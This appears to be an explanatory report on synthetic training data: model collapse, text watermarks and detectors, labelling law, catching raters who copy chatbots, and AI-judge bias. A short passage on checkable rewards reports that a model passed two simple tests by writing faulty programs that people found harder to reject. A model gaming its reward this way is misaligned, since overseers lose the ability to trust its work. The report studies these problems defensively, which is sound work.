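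Amin and colleagues ask what a developer can do when no one can tell which examples are synthetic. They consider a model that learns to sort examples into two classes. In each round, some of the new labels come from the previous model and the rest come from the true rule. They prove that the usual approach, choosing the rule that fits the most labels, can stop improving the model once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model. This can happen even in a task as simple as finding the right cut-off on a line, because most of the new labels repeat the previous model's mistake wherever it was wrong.

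Other methods can provably learn the correct rule even when most labels are synthetic, given unlimited computing power. The proof uses an idealised setting in which every label that doesn't come from the previous model is correct. A developer who knows what that model would have answered can therefore trust any new label that contradicts it, and use that label to correct the model's mistake. On the real web, people make mistakes too, and the text comes from many companies' models, so a contradiction is much weaker evidence.

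The same paper has a simpler result about estimating an average. If only the first batch of data is real and every later batch comes from the current model, the average of all the data ends up with about 1.645 times the squared error of the first batch's average, the same limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found. In this case, the developer would do better to ignore the synthetic batches.

### Self-training on larger language models

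*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated self-training in models much larger than those in the early studies of collapse. The models were two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In each round, the model generated a billion tokens of text and then continued its pretraining on that text alone. In some versions of the experiment it wrote freely, and in others it continued the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

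After three rounds, the smaller model's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Both models also became slightly worse at predicting their original training data. These losses were consistent but small, much milder than the decline in Shumailov and colleagues' model, which produced nonsense about jackrabbits after nine generations.

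The researchers also tried three filters on the smaller model. The model generated three times as much text as needed, and they kept either the third that was most predictable to the model, the middle third or the least predictable third. After one round, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 before training. The first two filters may have prevented the small loss, though differences this small could be chance. No filter made the model better than it was before training. This is what the programming example would suggest, since a filter based on the model's own predictions adds no outside information.

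Nakamura and colleagues checked whether the training procedure was to blame by training the original models on a billion tokens from the mixture used in OLMo 2's second stage of pretraining. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger model's stayed at 65.3. The paper also reports a score of 66.3 for the smaller model after more training on its original corpus, but that result looks doubtful because the same treatment made the larger model slightly worse.

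Poor quality seems to explain the losses better than a lack of variety does. The researchers measured how similar the generated texts were in meaning and found no consistent link between similarity and the scores. GPT-4o compared synthetic texts with texts from the original corpus and rated the original as better training data in 77–86% of cases after the first round of free writing and 90–98% after the third. But average similarity is a crude measure of variety, because a corpus could lose every mention of a rare disease without its average changing noticeably.

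Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models do not improve by training on their own unguided output, and that successful self-training depends on knowledge people build into the process, for example through well-designed prompts and filters. The first conclusion is well supported for these two models. The second plausibly explains other teams' successes, but Nakamura and colleagues did not test a more carefully designed process.

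Pretraining on a mixture can turn out better, as it did with the rephrased web text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*.

### Synthetic data that developers choose

Developers have used synthetic text in pretraining for years. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) collected statements from several of them in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on computer code, posts from the programming site Stack Overflow and synthetic "textbook" data. It added filtered web pages for the next version and described a later version's data as a combination of public web data and synthetic text. Microsoft also used synthetic data in fine-tuning to fill gaps in the model's mathematical reasoning.

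OpenAI lists earlier GPT models as sources of data for GPT-6 Astra, so the practice has continued in much larger models. Developers evidently expect such data to help, and they can compare versions of a model trained with and without it. Their statements are not evidence that the unlabelled synthetic text in web crawls is harmless, because nobody chose that text for what it could teach a model.

Vu and colleagues found that models trained on one another's output can learn concepts missing from their own data, but may also become more alike. If several companies generate training examples with the same few models, their own models may all pick up the same habits.

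### Is collapse already visible?

In June 2026, 404 Media reported on one of those habits. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026) describes how chatbots from different companies kept inventing a character with this name. Daniel May, a software engineer, had noticed the pattern earlier in the year. Elias Thorne also appeared on Amazon, as the hero of fantasy novels and as the supposed author of handbooks on alternative cancer treatments.

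Cole's article draws on a study by Hamilton and Mimno (2026), *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* They collected 20,000 stories by giving five short prompts, such as "Tell me a story", to four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one word from a set of 11. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%, and 56% of the stories by Anthropic's model had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

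Researchers usually call this mode collapse, rather than the model collapse they had warned about. In mode collapse, a model keeps giving only a few of the many answers it could give. Repeated training on synthetic data can cause this, but so can a single round of RLHF, because optimising hard for a score favours the top-scoring kind of answer.

Hamilton and Mimno could look for the cause because the Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 model. The table shows how many times "Elias" appeared per million words.

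| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary English novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Stories in its later training data | 52.7 |
| The 20,000 generated stories | 2,428 |

The name is nearly as rare in the web fiction as in published novels, so synthetic web pages are an unlikely source of the habit, at least in OLMo 3. The name is much more common in the data for the later stages of training, but still 46 times rarer than in the generated stories. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, because many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, while a request for a story with no other details leaves the model to invent a name.

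The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for fine-tuning on examples, 8.0% of the preferred answers in the preference data and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning. This suggests that preference training may have played a part, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers, so we can't tell whether the rejected ones mentioned lighthouses just as often. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and leaves lighthouse keepers as the safe choice. They did not test this explanation, which Dellinger (2026) repeated in Gizmodo in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*

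In an email to Cole, Hamilton offered an explanation closer to model collapse. WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, includes 166 that mention "Elias". Models trained on WildChat copied the style, and developers then used those models to generate newer datasets. "It's like a virus," Hamilton wrote. This would be repeated training on model output, but through datasets that developers chose rather than pages that crawlers happened to collect. It is hard to say how much WildChat contributed, because the study found that only 2.6% of the stories derived from it contained any of the 11 words, a lower share than in most of the other sources.

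Such sameness also predates the current web. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes how GPT-4, a model that first appeared in March 2023, kept returning to the same ideas in 100 continuations of a Franz Kafka story. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) asked people which of two stories was closer to a third, and found that model-written stories were consistently more alike than human ones across model families and sizes. Without comparable tests of successive models over several years, it is unclear whether the problem is getting worse.

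The name Elias Thorne could still enter future pretraining data. It has spread to self-published books, YouTube videos and fake news sites, and crawlers will collect some of these. A model trained on that data may then learn the name from the web as well as from its fine-tuning data.

Measurements of model capabilities suggest there has been no general decline. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task a model completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

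These results rule out collapse for now, if "collapse" means that new models are worse overall than old ones, but they don't rule out a loss of variety or of rare facts. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may have been slower where answers are hard to check. A model could therefore get much better at programming while its stories become more alike and its answers about rare diseases become less accurate. To test for a loss of rare facts, a developer could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on web pages from before 2022 and one on recent pages, and compare how accurately they answer questions about obscure facts that were already online in 2021.

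## Tracing the origin of web text and media

Developers need provenance, or evidence of where each page came from, to compare pages from before 2022 with recent ones or to keep synthetic text out of a corpus. Web pages seldom include this evidence, so developers have to piece it together from archive dates, digital labels, statistical tests and their own records.

### Text from before 2022

The date of an archived copy is the most reliable evidence of a text's origin. If Common Crawl stored a page in 2019, ChatGPT cannot have written it. Developers have to use the archive's own copy, because the date printed on a page may be false and the owner may have changed the text since. Even old copies contain some machine-written text, since programs were translating pages and filling in templates long before 2022. But they contain very little text from modern language models, as Visokay and colleagues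 confirmed with a commercial detector.

Old printed books offer similar certainty. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, a book database company, was offering to source printed books for AI developers and advertising them as free of synthetic text. The offer covered orders of 1,000 to 1 million books, according to Fortune (2026). Nine days after the first report, ISBNdb withdrew the offer in a note on its website. The company denied ever having bought, scanned or sold a book for AI training and called the pages advertising the offer a "test of market interest", 404 Media reported.

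There is better evidence that other companies buy books in bulk. For 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, reporters hid a tracking device in a rare book and followed it to an Amazon site in Las Vegas, where the company scans books for AI training and destroys them. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article that draws on Anthropic's internal documents, reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of printed books within about a year. According to Fortune, Anthropic says it buys through regular commercial markets and does not acquire or destroy rare books.

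Developers may have made these purchases for reasons other than avoiding synthetic text. Books are carefully edited, and a US judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully buy books and scan them for training, but not download pirated copies. The claim that buyers want text untouched by AI comes mainly from ISBNdb's advertising.

### Signed metadata

Images and other files can carry a Content Credential, a signed note in the file's metadata. The format follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software use. The software that makes or edits an image computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds a statement about its origin, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the image, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

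A valid credential shows who signed the statement and that the file has not changed since. It doesn't show that the picture is what it seems, because a camera would also sign a photograph of a synthetic image on a screen. OpenAI acknowledges that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can remove or break credentials, so a missing credential is no evidence that a person made the image.

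This method is of little use for web text, because a credential is attached to a file and doesn't carry over when someone copies a chatbot's answer into a web page. A developer could build an image collection from photographs with intact camera credentials, but it would exclude most existing photographs.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but a program with the right key can detect it. In a simplified version, four steps produce each new token:

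1. The model works out how likely each possible next token is, as usual.
2. The software draws two candidates at random according to those probabilities. After "The explanation is", they might be "simple" and "straightforward".
3. A formula combines a secret key with the last few tokens and gives every possible next token a value of 0 or 1, much like a coin toss. The same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same values.
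4. If only one candidate has the value 1, it wins. Otherwise, the software picks one of the two at random.

When the candidates differ, the winner has the value 1 three quarters of the time, because it has the value 0 only if both candidates do. When both draws produce the same token, there is nothing to choose and the chance is one half. Therefore:

share of 1s = 1/2 + 1/4 × chance that the candidates differ

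Anyone with the key can recompute the values for a text without running the model. If the candidates differ half the time, a watermarked passage of 200 tokens contains 125 ones on average, while a human-written passage contains about 100, with a standard deviation of 7. A test that flags passages with at least 117 ones wrongly flags about 1% of human passages and catches about 89% of watermarked ones. For passages of 100 tokens, a test with the same false alarm rate catches about 58%.

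The values change with the preceding words, so the watermark doesn't make the model favour "simple" everywhere. Averaged over many contexts, each word comes up as often as it would without the watermark. The watermark adds almost no signal where the model has only one likely next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, both candidates will almost always be "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker signal than essays.

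SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, extends this idea to a knockout tournament with more candidates and a fresh set of values in each round. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested the effect on quality by giving some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers, and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Raters who compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side saw no difference either.

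Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking synthetic content, says that influencing word choice to mark AI-generated text reduces quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). She says this is why the code sets a minimum of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. She was replying to some critics' argument, which they still make, that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse.

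### Which models have watermarks

Google uses SynthID in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including some released long before the EU's rules. The marks apply worldwide and when customers use Claude through other companies' cloud services. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes settings that control how the model picks words.

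OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. In October, customers who build on OpenAI's models could opt in to watermarking, and the company planned to start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. By OpenAI's own figures, its test catches about 80% of 200-token watermarked passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 17% once someone has changed a quarter of the words.

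That fall is steep because each word's value depends on the few words before it, so changing one word also prevents the test from recovering the values of the next few. In general, the more someone rewrites a text, the weaker its watermark becomes, and short texts lose it soonest.

A watermark match shows that a particular company's model probably wrote or heavily edited the text, but not which of the two it did. The absence of a match shows very little, since another company's model or an older model may have written the text. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out.

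But watermark tests are less likely than style detectors to mistake human writing for machine writing. Sean Goedecke, a software developer, points out that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark. Longer texts also make a watermark test more certain. In the simplified scheme, an average watermarked passage of 800 tokens scores seven standard deviations above chance, which almost no human text would reach. Checking more pages won't correct a style detector that mistakes a site's template for machine writing.

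### Traces in models trained on watermarked text

A watermark can leave a faint trace in a model trained on the marked text. Researchers call this radioactivity and have found it in models fine-tuned on watermarked answers. Because its key stays the same, the watermark favours the same next words whenever the same few words recur. A model trained on enough of this text learns some of these patterns.

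The trace is too weak to detect in a single answer, but a tester can combine many answers. Suppose 50.5% of the tokens in a model's output score one under another company's key, instead of the 50% expected by chance. In 200 tokens, that is one extra one, which could easily be chance. In 250,000 tokens, it is 1,250 extra ones, or five standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. The tester has to count repeated phrases only once, because a single phrase that happens to contain many ones could otherwise produce the whole excess.

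Radioactivity can show that a model learned from another model's output, which would be useful to a company that suspects a rival of copying its chatbot. The tester needs the watermark key and a large sample of the model's answers. The result comes too late to clean the training data and doesn't identify which documents were synthetic, so a developer who wants to prevent harm has to look for watermarks before training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) includes this screening among the proposed ways to avoid model collapse.

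### Detectors as filters

Detectors work without cooperation from the companies that make the models, so a developer can run one on any page and discard what it flags. Suppose 24% of pages are synthetic, and the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human pages. Out of 1,000 pages, the developer would discard 192 of the 240 synthetic pages and about 8 of the 760 human pages. About 800 pages would remain, of which 48, or 6%, would be synthetic.

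The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates. The second row uses Open Pangram's results on English text, and the third uses its 36% detection rate for other languages.

| Synthetic pages caught | Human pages wrongly flagged | Synthetic share after filtering | Human pages lost per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 6% | 8 |
| 72% | 4.5% | 8% | 34 |
| 36% | 1% | 17% | 8 |

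The synthetic pages that remain after filtering are the ones the detector rated most likely to be human-written. Many may come from the newest models, whose text He and Govindan's method failed to recognise. A developer who checked the filtered data with the same detector would find almost no synthetic text left.

False alarms also affect some writers far more than others. A filter based on Open Pangram would discard more than a quarter of the human pages that mix English with another language. Detectors that rely on perplexity may wrongly flag simple or formulaic text, including plain-language guides, legal notices and some writing by people using a second language.

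A detector with a low overall false-alarm rate can still wrongly flag many of one group's pages. Suppose a group writes 2% of all human pages and the detector wrongly flags 20% of that group's pages. The overall false-alarm rate can be only 1%, but removing the flagged pages reduces the group's share of the human text to about 1.6%. Developers may need human writing from such a group to keep rare words and facts in the data.

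### Testing a whole corpus

A developer may only need to know whether a batch of documents contains a lot of synthetic text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a test for this that combines three statistics:

- the variety of words, which may shrink in synthetic text
- the frequency of rare phrases, which synthetic text may use less
- the disagreement among three small language models about how predictable each document is, which is usually lower for synthetic text

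The test averages each statistic over the batch and compares the results with text from before generative models were common. It then combines the differences into one score:

score = √((f - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f - μ))

Here f holds the batch's three averages, μ holds the normal values, and Σ describes how much the statistics vary in clean text and how closely they move together. If the three statistics were unrelated, the score would be the square root of the sum of their squared deviations, measured in standard deviations. A batch that was 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from normal would score √(4 + 1 + 4), or 3. When two statistics usually move together, the formula avoids counting the same deviation twice.

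The team measured false alarms on six kinds of text, including news, legal contracts and source code, with a target rate of 5%. When they set the threshold with the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the rate reached 21.1% for encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. Setting it with a separate set of 100 clean documents lowered the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% for all six kinds.

To test detection, the researchers compared 12 human documents with 12 synthetic ones from each of four small models. A synthetic document scored higher than a human one in 82–96% of pairs, even when none of the three judging models was related to the model that wrote the text. But this comparison scored single documents, and the results varied a lot between runs. The published results don't give the share of contaminated batches that the test would catch at the 5% threshold.

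Even the combination of statistics remains unproven. In a test that used repetitive, hand-written filler as contamination, word variety alone correlated more strongly with the amount of filler (0.97) than the full score did (0.93). The researchers expect the other two statistics to matter more for fluent text. They did not compare their method with Binoculars, and the clean documents in their false-alarm test came from templates, except for the source code.

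The researchers also tried removing the most suspicious parts of a small dataset that contained eight invented facts. Cleaning could not help much because the model trained on the full dataset learned nearly all of the facts. Removing three quarters of the data also removed some of the documents that contained the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version and from 87.5% to 62.5% in the other.

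Computing time is another obstacle. The full test took roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on one processor core, with no attempt to speed it up. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need at least 37 million processor hours. Graphics processors would reduce this considerably, but Myakala and colleagues had none, so they couldn't measure by how much. SynthSentry's design is clearly described and its small tests are encouraging, but there is no evidence yet that it improves a model.

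### Records of dataset sources

People who assemble a dataset can record where each document came from, when they collected it and which programs have changed it. This record takes little effort to make at the time and is hard to reconstruct later. It is most useful for synthetic data that developers add on purpose, because they know which model produced it.

Labels can become misleading when datasets are merged without records of their origins. For example, Skywork's mixed preference data was mistaken for human choices. Because OLMo 3's training data is published, Hamilton and Mimno could trace the name "Elias" through the model's training.

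A provenance record is limited to the information available when it is made. For example, a crawler can accurately record that a page came from a local newspaper in 2025 even if a chatbot wrote the article. Such records help developers trace a known problem to its source, but they don't detect unlabelled synthetic text.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The European Commission says the marking duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a transition period. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives the start date as 2 December 2026, which was probably the end of that period.

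A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories have to combine several marking methods, including signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the code applies to text longer than 200 tokens, and providers must forbid users to remove the watermark. A study for the European Commission (2026) found current methods of marking text promising, with reservations.

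The duty to label text visibly is much narrower. According to Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, it generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest. Even then, the text needs no label if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A content farm with thousands of articles about eggs would probably need no visible labels.

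California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to put information about origin into synthetic images, video and audio, but not text, as the think tank CEPA notes. China goes further by requiring both visible and hidden labels. The hidden labels go into a file's metadata, so they have the same weakness as Content Credentials.

### Which marks survive in scraped data

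Developers usually extract the main text of a web page and discard the rest. This removes any notice in the page's margin or label in its code unless the crawler saves it separately. Metadata from the original file is usually lost before then. A text watermark has the best chance of surviving because it is a pattern in the words and is copied with them. The watermark is harder to find if the developer cuts pages into short passages or the page's owner has mixed the text with other writing.

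Most of the synthetic text now on the web never had a watermark. The 24% share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026 built up almost entirely before Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text, and adding a watermark to a model doesn't mark the text it has already generated.

New pages will be only somewhat easier to identify. Suppose 60% of new synthetic pages come from models with watermarks, half of these go online unchanged, and people change a quarter of the words in the rest. Using OpenAI's detection rates for 200-token passages, 80% for unchanged text and 17% for edited text, a developer with every company's watermark key would catch 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.17), or about 29%, of the new synthetic pages. Removing them would reduce a synthetic share of 24% to about 18%. Detection rates would be higher for longer pages.

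However, no developer has every key. In early December, Anthropic offered its detector only to organisations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to selected companies that have to check their own use of Claude. The offer did not include rival developers who want to clean a web crawl. Each company can at least search for its own models' output, which would help prevent a model from learning from its predecessors, but would not stop it from learning mistakes in the output of other companies' models.

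### Why origin is a poor guide to quality

A developer can't tell from a page's origin whether it is accurate. Old human text also contains the myth about draining sinks, and the content-farm pages in Yu and colleagues' simulation were more accurate than the originals. A developer who removes synthetic text to improve accuracy therefore needs to check that the remaining text is more accurate than what was removed.

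Much writing also has no single origin. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own press releases could end up with documents that carry an AI mark. This is less likely for corrections than for translations, because Anthropic explains that light proofreading may change too few words for the mark to register, whereas Claude chooses every word of a translation. If a doctor describes a rare disease in Portuguese and Claude translates the article into English, a watermark filter could remove knowledge that came entirely from a human. The same filter would keep a chatbot's false claim if someone had rewritten it in their own words.

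Old text also goes out of date. A corpus that ends in 2021 can't include a treatment that doctors adopted in 2024, and it may still contain advice to use the one they abandoned. Developers could use old archives for subjects that change slowly and apply stricter standards to newer pages, for example by favouring well-linked sites. However, these sites may contain less about the obscure subjects where human writing is scarce.

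## Verifying human ratings and relying on fewer of them

The origin of a rating is even harder to determine than that of a web page, because a choice between A and B has no style for a detector to examine and no words to carry a watermark. Developers can still compare a rater's choices with other people's, monitor how the rater works, or replace some human ratings with another source of feedback.

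A model's ratings can also closely resemble a person's. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tested whether a language model could join a group of human raters without noticeably changing how well their ratings agreed. The model could do so for film ratings from MovieLens, but the test could not establish this for political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

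Zhang and colleagues base their method on peer prediction, which scores a person's answers by comparing them with other people's, so the developer doesn't need to know the correct answers. Peer prediction rewards two raters for agreeing on the same question, but subtracts the agreement between their answers to different questions, which shows how often they would match by luck. Without this subtraction, if 95% of the messages in a batch were harmless, a rater could score well by calling all of them harmless.

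Raters who secretly use the same chatbot would still do well, because their answers match on the same question more often than on different ones. To remove this advantage, Zhang and colleagues compare raters only on questions where a model gave the same answer:

1. The developer has a model answer every question and groups the questions by the model's choice.
2. Within each group, the developer measures how often a rater's choice matches another rater's choice on the same question.
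3. The developer subtracts how often the two raters' choices match on different questions from that group.
4. The rater's score is the average result across the groups, weighted by their size.

Suppose the model chose A on 100 questions, and two careful raters both choose A on 60 of them, both choose B on 20 and disagree on 20. Their choices on the same question match 80% of the time. Each rater chooses A 70% of the time, so their choices on different questions match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Each rater's score is the difference, 0.80 - 0.58 = 0.22.

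A rater who copies the model always chooses A here. That choice matches a careful rater's 70% of the time, whether the two are answering the same question or different ones, so the pair scores 0. Two copiers match every time in both comparisons, so they also score 0. The careful raters score higher because they noticed some of the same cases in which the model was wrong, or at least in which its choice differed from people's.

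A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so raters who copy from it can have information in common that the developer's own sample of answers misses. The method works as long as careful raters have more of this extra information in common with one another than copiers have with anyone. It also assumes that the questions are similar in kind, that the raters are broadly interchangeable, and that cheats either copy an answer or guess. Zhang and colleagues prove that raters who form their own opinion and then blend it with a chatbot's can sometimes outscore honest raters.

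The score doesn't measure truth. If many raters believe the myth about draining sinks and the model's answers don't reflect it, the raters' shared mistake will raise their scores.

### How well peer prediction works

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets. One contained 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had judged for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other contained 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts. The researchers replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied a model's answers, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common answer.

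For the chatbot comparisons, the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model that the copiers used | New method | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.93 | 0.97 |

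The new method had a clear advantage only against GPT-4, the strongest model in the test. Copies of weaker models' choices probably stood out as unusual, so simpler methods could find them. GPT-4's choices were much closer to people's, and today's models may be closer still.

The method becomes less reliable when many raters use the same model. Even after the correction, the answers of two GPT-4 copiers shared slightly more information than those of two people (0.256 against 0.225 on the researchers' scale). The method still worked because at most 20% of the raters copied a model, so a copier's answers were usually compared with a non-copier's. If most raters used GPT-4, copiers would mostly be compared with one another and could outscore honest raters. A developer who doesn't know which model raters use can repeat the calculation with several models and take each rater's lowest score.

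A value of 0.85 is also too low to justify dismissing raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters copy a model, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters would catch about 43% of the copiers, so the developer would accuse about 43 copiers and 45 honest raters. A low score is therefore better used as a reason to check the rater's work more closely.

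### Watching how raters work

Asking a rater the same question twice takes little effort and can reveal careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of questions, sometimes reworded or with the answers reordered. But honest people often fail such tests. When two prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the pairs of harm ratings differed by more than 15 points out of 100. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. A chatbot might well give the same answer twice, so a strict consistency test could remove honest raters and keep those who copy from one.

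Records of copying, pasting and typing are more useful for checking written answers than choices, but people can evade them even when writing. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk workers, 13.7% of the responses lacked the usual typing records, perhaps because some workers had disabled the monitoring code. One worker still submitted 72 words on why Ada Lovelace would make a good dinner guest, praising her "poetic curiosity". A rater who only has to click on a choice can photograph the screen with a phone and leave no record of copying. Slow work proves little, but very fast work is a good reason to check a rating, whether or not the rater used a chatbot.

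Identity checks can stop one person from running several accounts, but they don't show who or what made a choice. Velutharambath and colleagues note that Prolific offers authenticity checks for free-text questions, but these wouldn't help when a rater only picks A or B. They also suggest supervised sessions when human judgement is essential. One researcher in their survey preferred to use a small in-house group and check its work at random. Supervision makes secret chatbot use harder, but it costs more and limits how many people can take part.

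The evidence that better pay discourages chatbot use is weak. A few of the researchers surveyed thought that fair pay, meaningful tasks and enough time would help. But in the study of Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories, workers used it more on longer and better-paid tasks. Higher pay may give raters time to work carefully, but it also makes cheating more profitable. Hiring experts has a similar limit, since their knowledge only helps if they do the rating themselves.

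Of the 31 surveyed researchers who had seen chatbot use and taken precautions, 21 had warned workers against it, 19 had used attention checks and 10 had disabled copying and pasting. These counts don't measure how well the precautions worked.

Monitoring can also harm honest raters. Typing records, screen recordings and identity documents can reveal private information, and a mistaken accusation can cost someone their income. Of the 44 researchers who had seen apparent chatbot use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, although most had relied on uncertain signs such as style. A fairer system would collect only necessary records, have a person review several kinds of evidence, and let the rater respond. Before punishing anyone, developers can also train a model with and without the suspicious ratings to see whether those ratings affect its behavior.

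### Rewards that a program can check

Developers don't need raters for code or mathematics when a program can compute the reward by running tests or comparing the final answer with the correct one. A proof checker can also confirm that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. Neither polished prose nor a rater's secret use of a chatbot affects such a reward.

But the reward covers only what the program checks. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model earned its reward by passing two simple tests and learned to write faulty programs that people found harder to reject. More thorough tests would help. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what the user intended.

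### AI judges and the text they prefer

For tasks without such a check, developers can ask a language model which of two answers is better. This is cheap, but AI judges have biases too. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. The models chose the model-written description more often than human judges did.

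Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results for five models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4's product descriptions won 77–95% of comparisons judged by models, depending on the model, and 36% of those judged by humans. The models preferred their own text to other models' by an estimated 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The data had an 80% chance of revealing a preference of 3.4 points.

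The order of the texts also affected the judges' choices. In the 27 sets of comparisons with enough detail, the typical judge was shown each pair in both orders and picked the same position both times in 40% of cases. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias but doesn't remove the preference for model-written text, which could lead a developer to discard good human examples.

### Preference leakage

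An AI judge may also favour a model that learned from the judge's own output or from a related model's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage, which is also the title of their paper. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a smaller model, called a student, on each set of answers and had the three large models judge the students against one another.

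The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate against Gemini's student, but Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 38%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's rate is 12 percentage points, or 24%, above it. If Gemini favours its own student to the same extent, the leakage score is 24%.

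The next table shows the average scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, both based on the small model Mistral 7B.

| How the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writing model had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

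The leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, and all the high scores involved Gemini, so some of the leakage may reflect how much Gemini's style differed from the other models' styles. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. It fell to 5.2% when the large models only chose between answers for preference training instead of writing the answers.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a simple classifier identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Style explains part of the effect, since the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style. Telling a judge to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

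These results are consistent with Żatuchin's. A general preference for model-written text matters most when one answer is human-written. It doesn't favor either of two synthetic answers, so smaller differences in style then have more influence.

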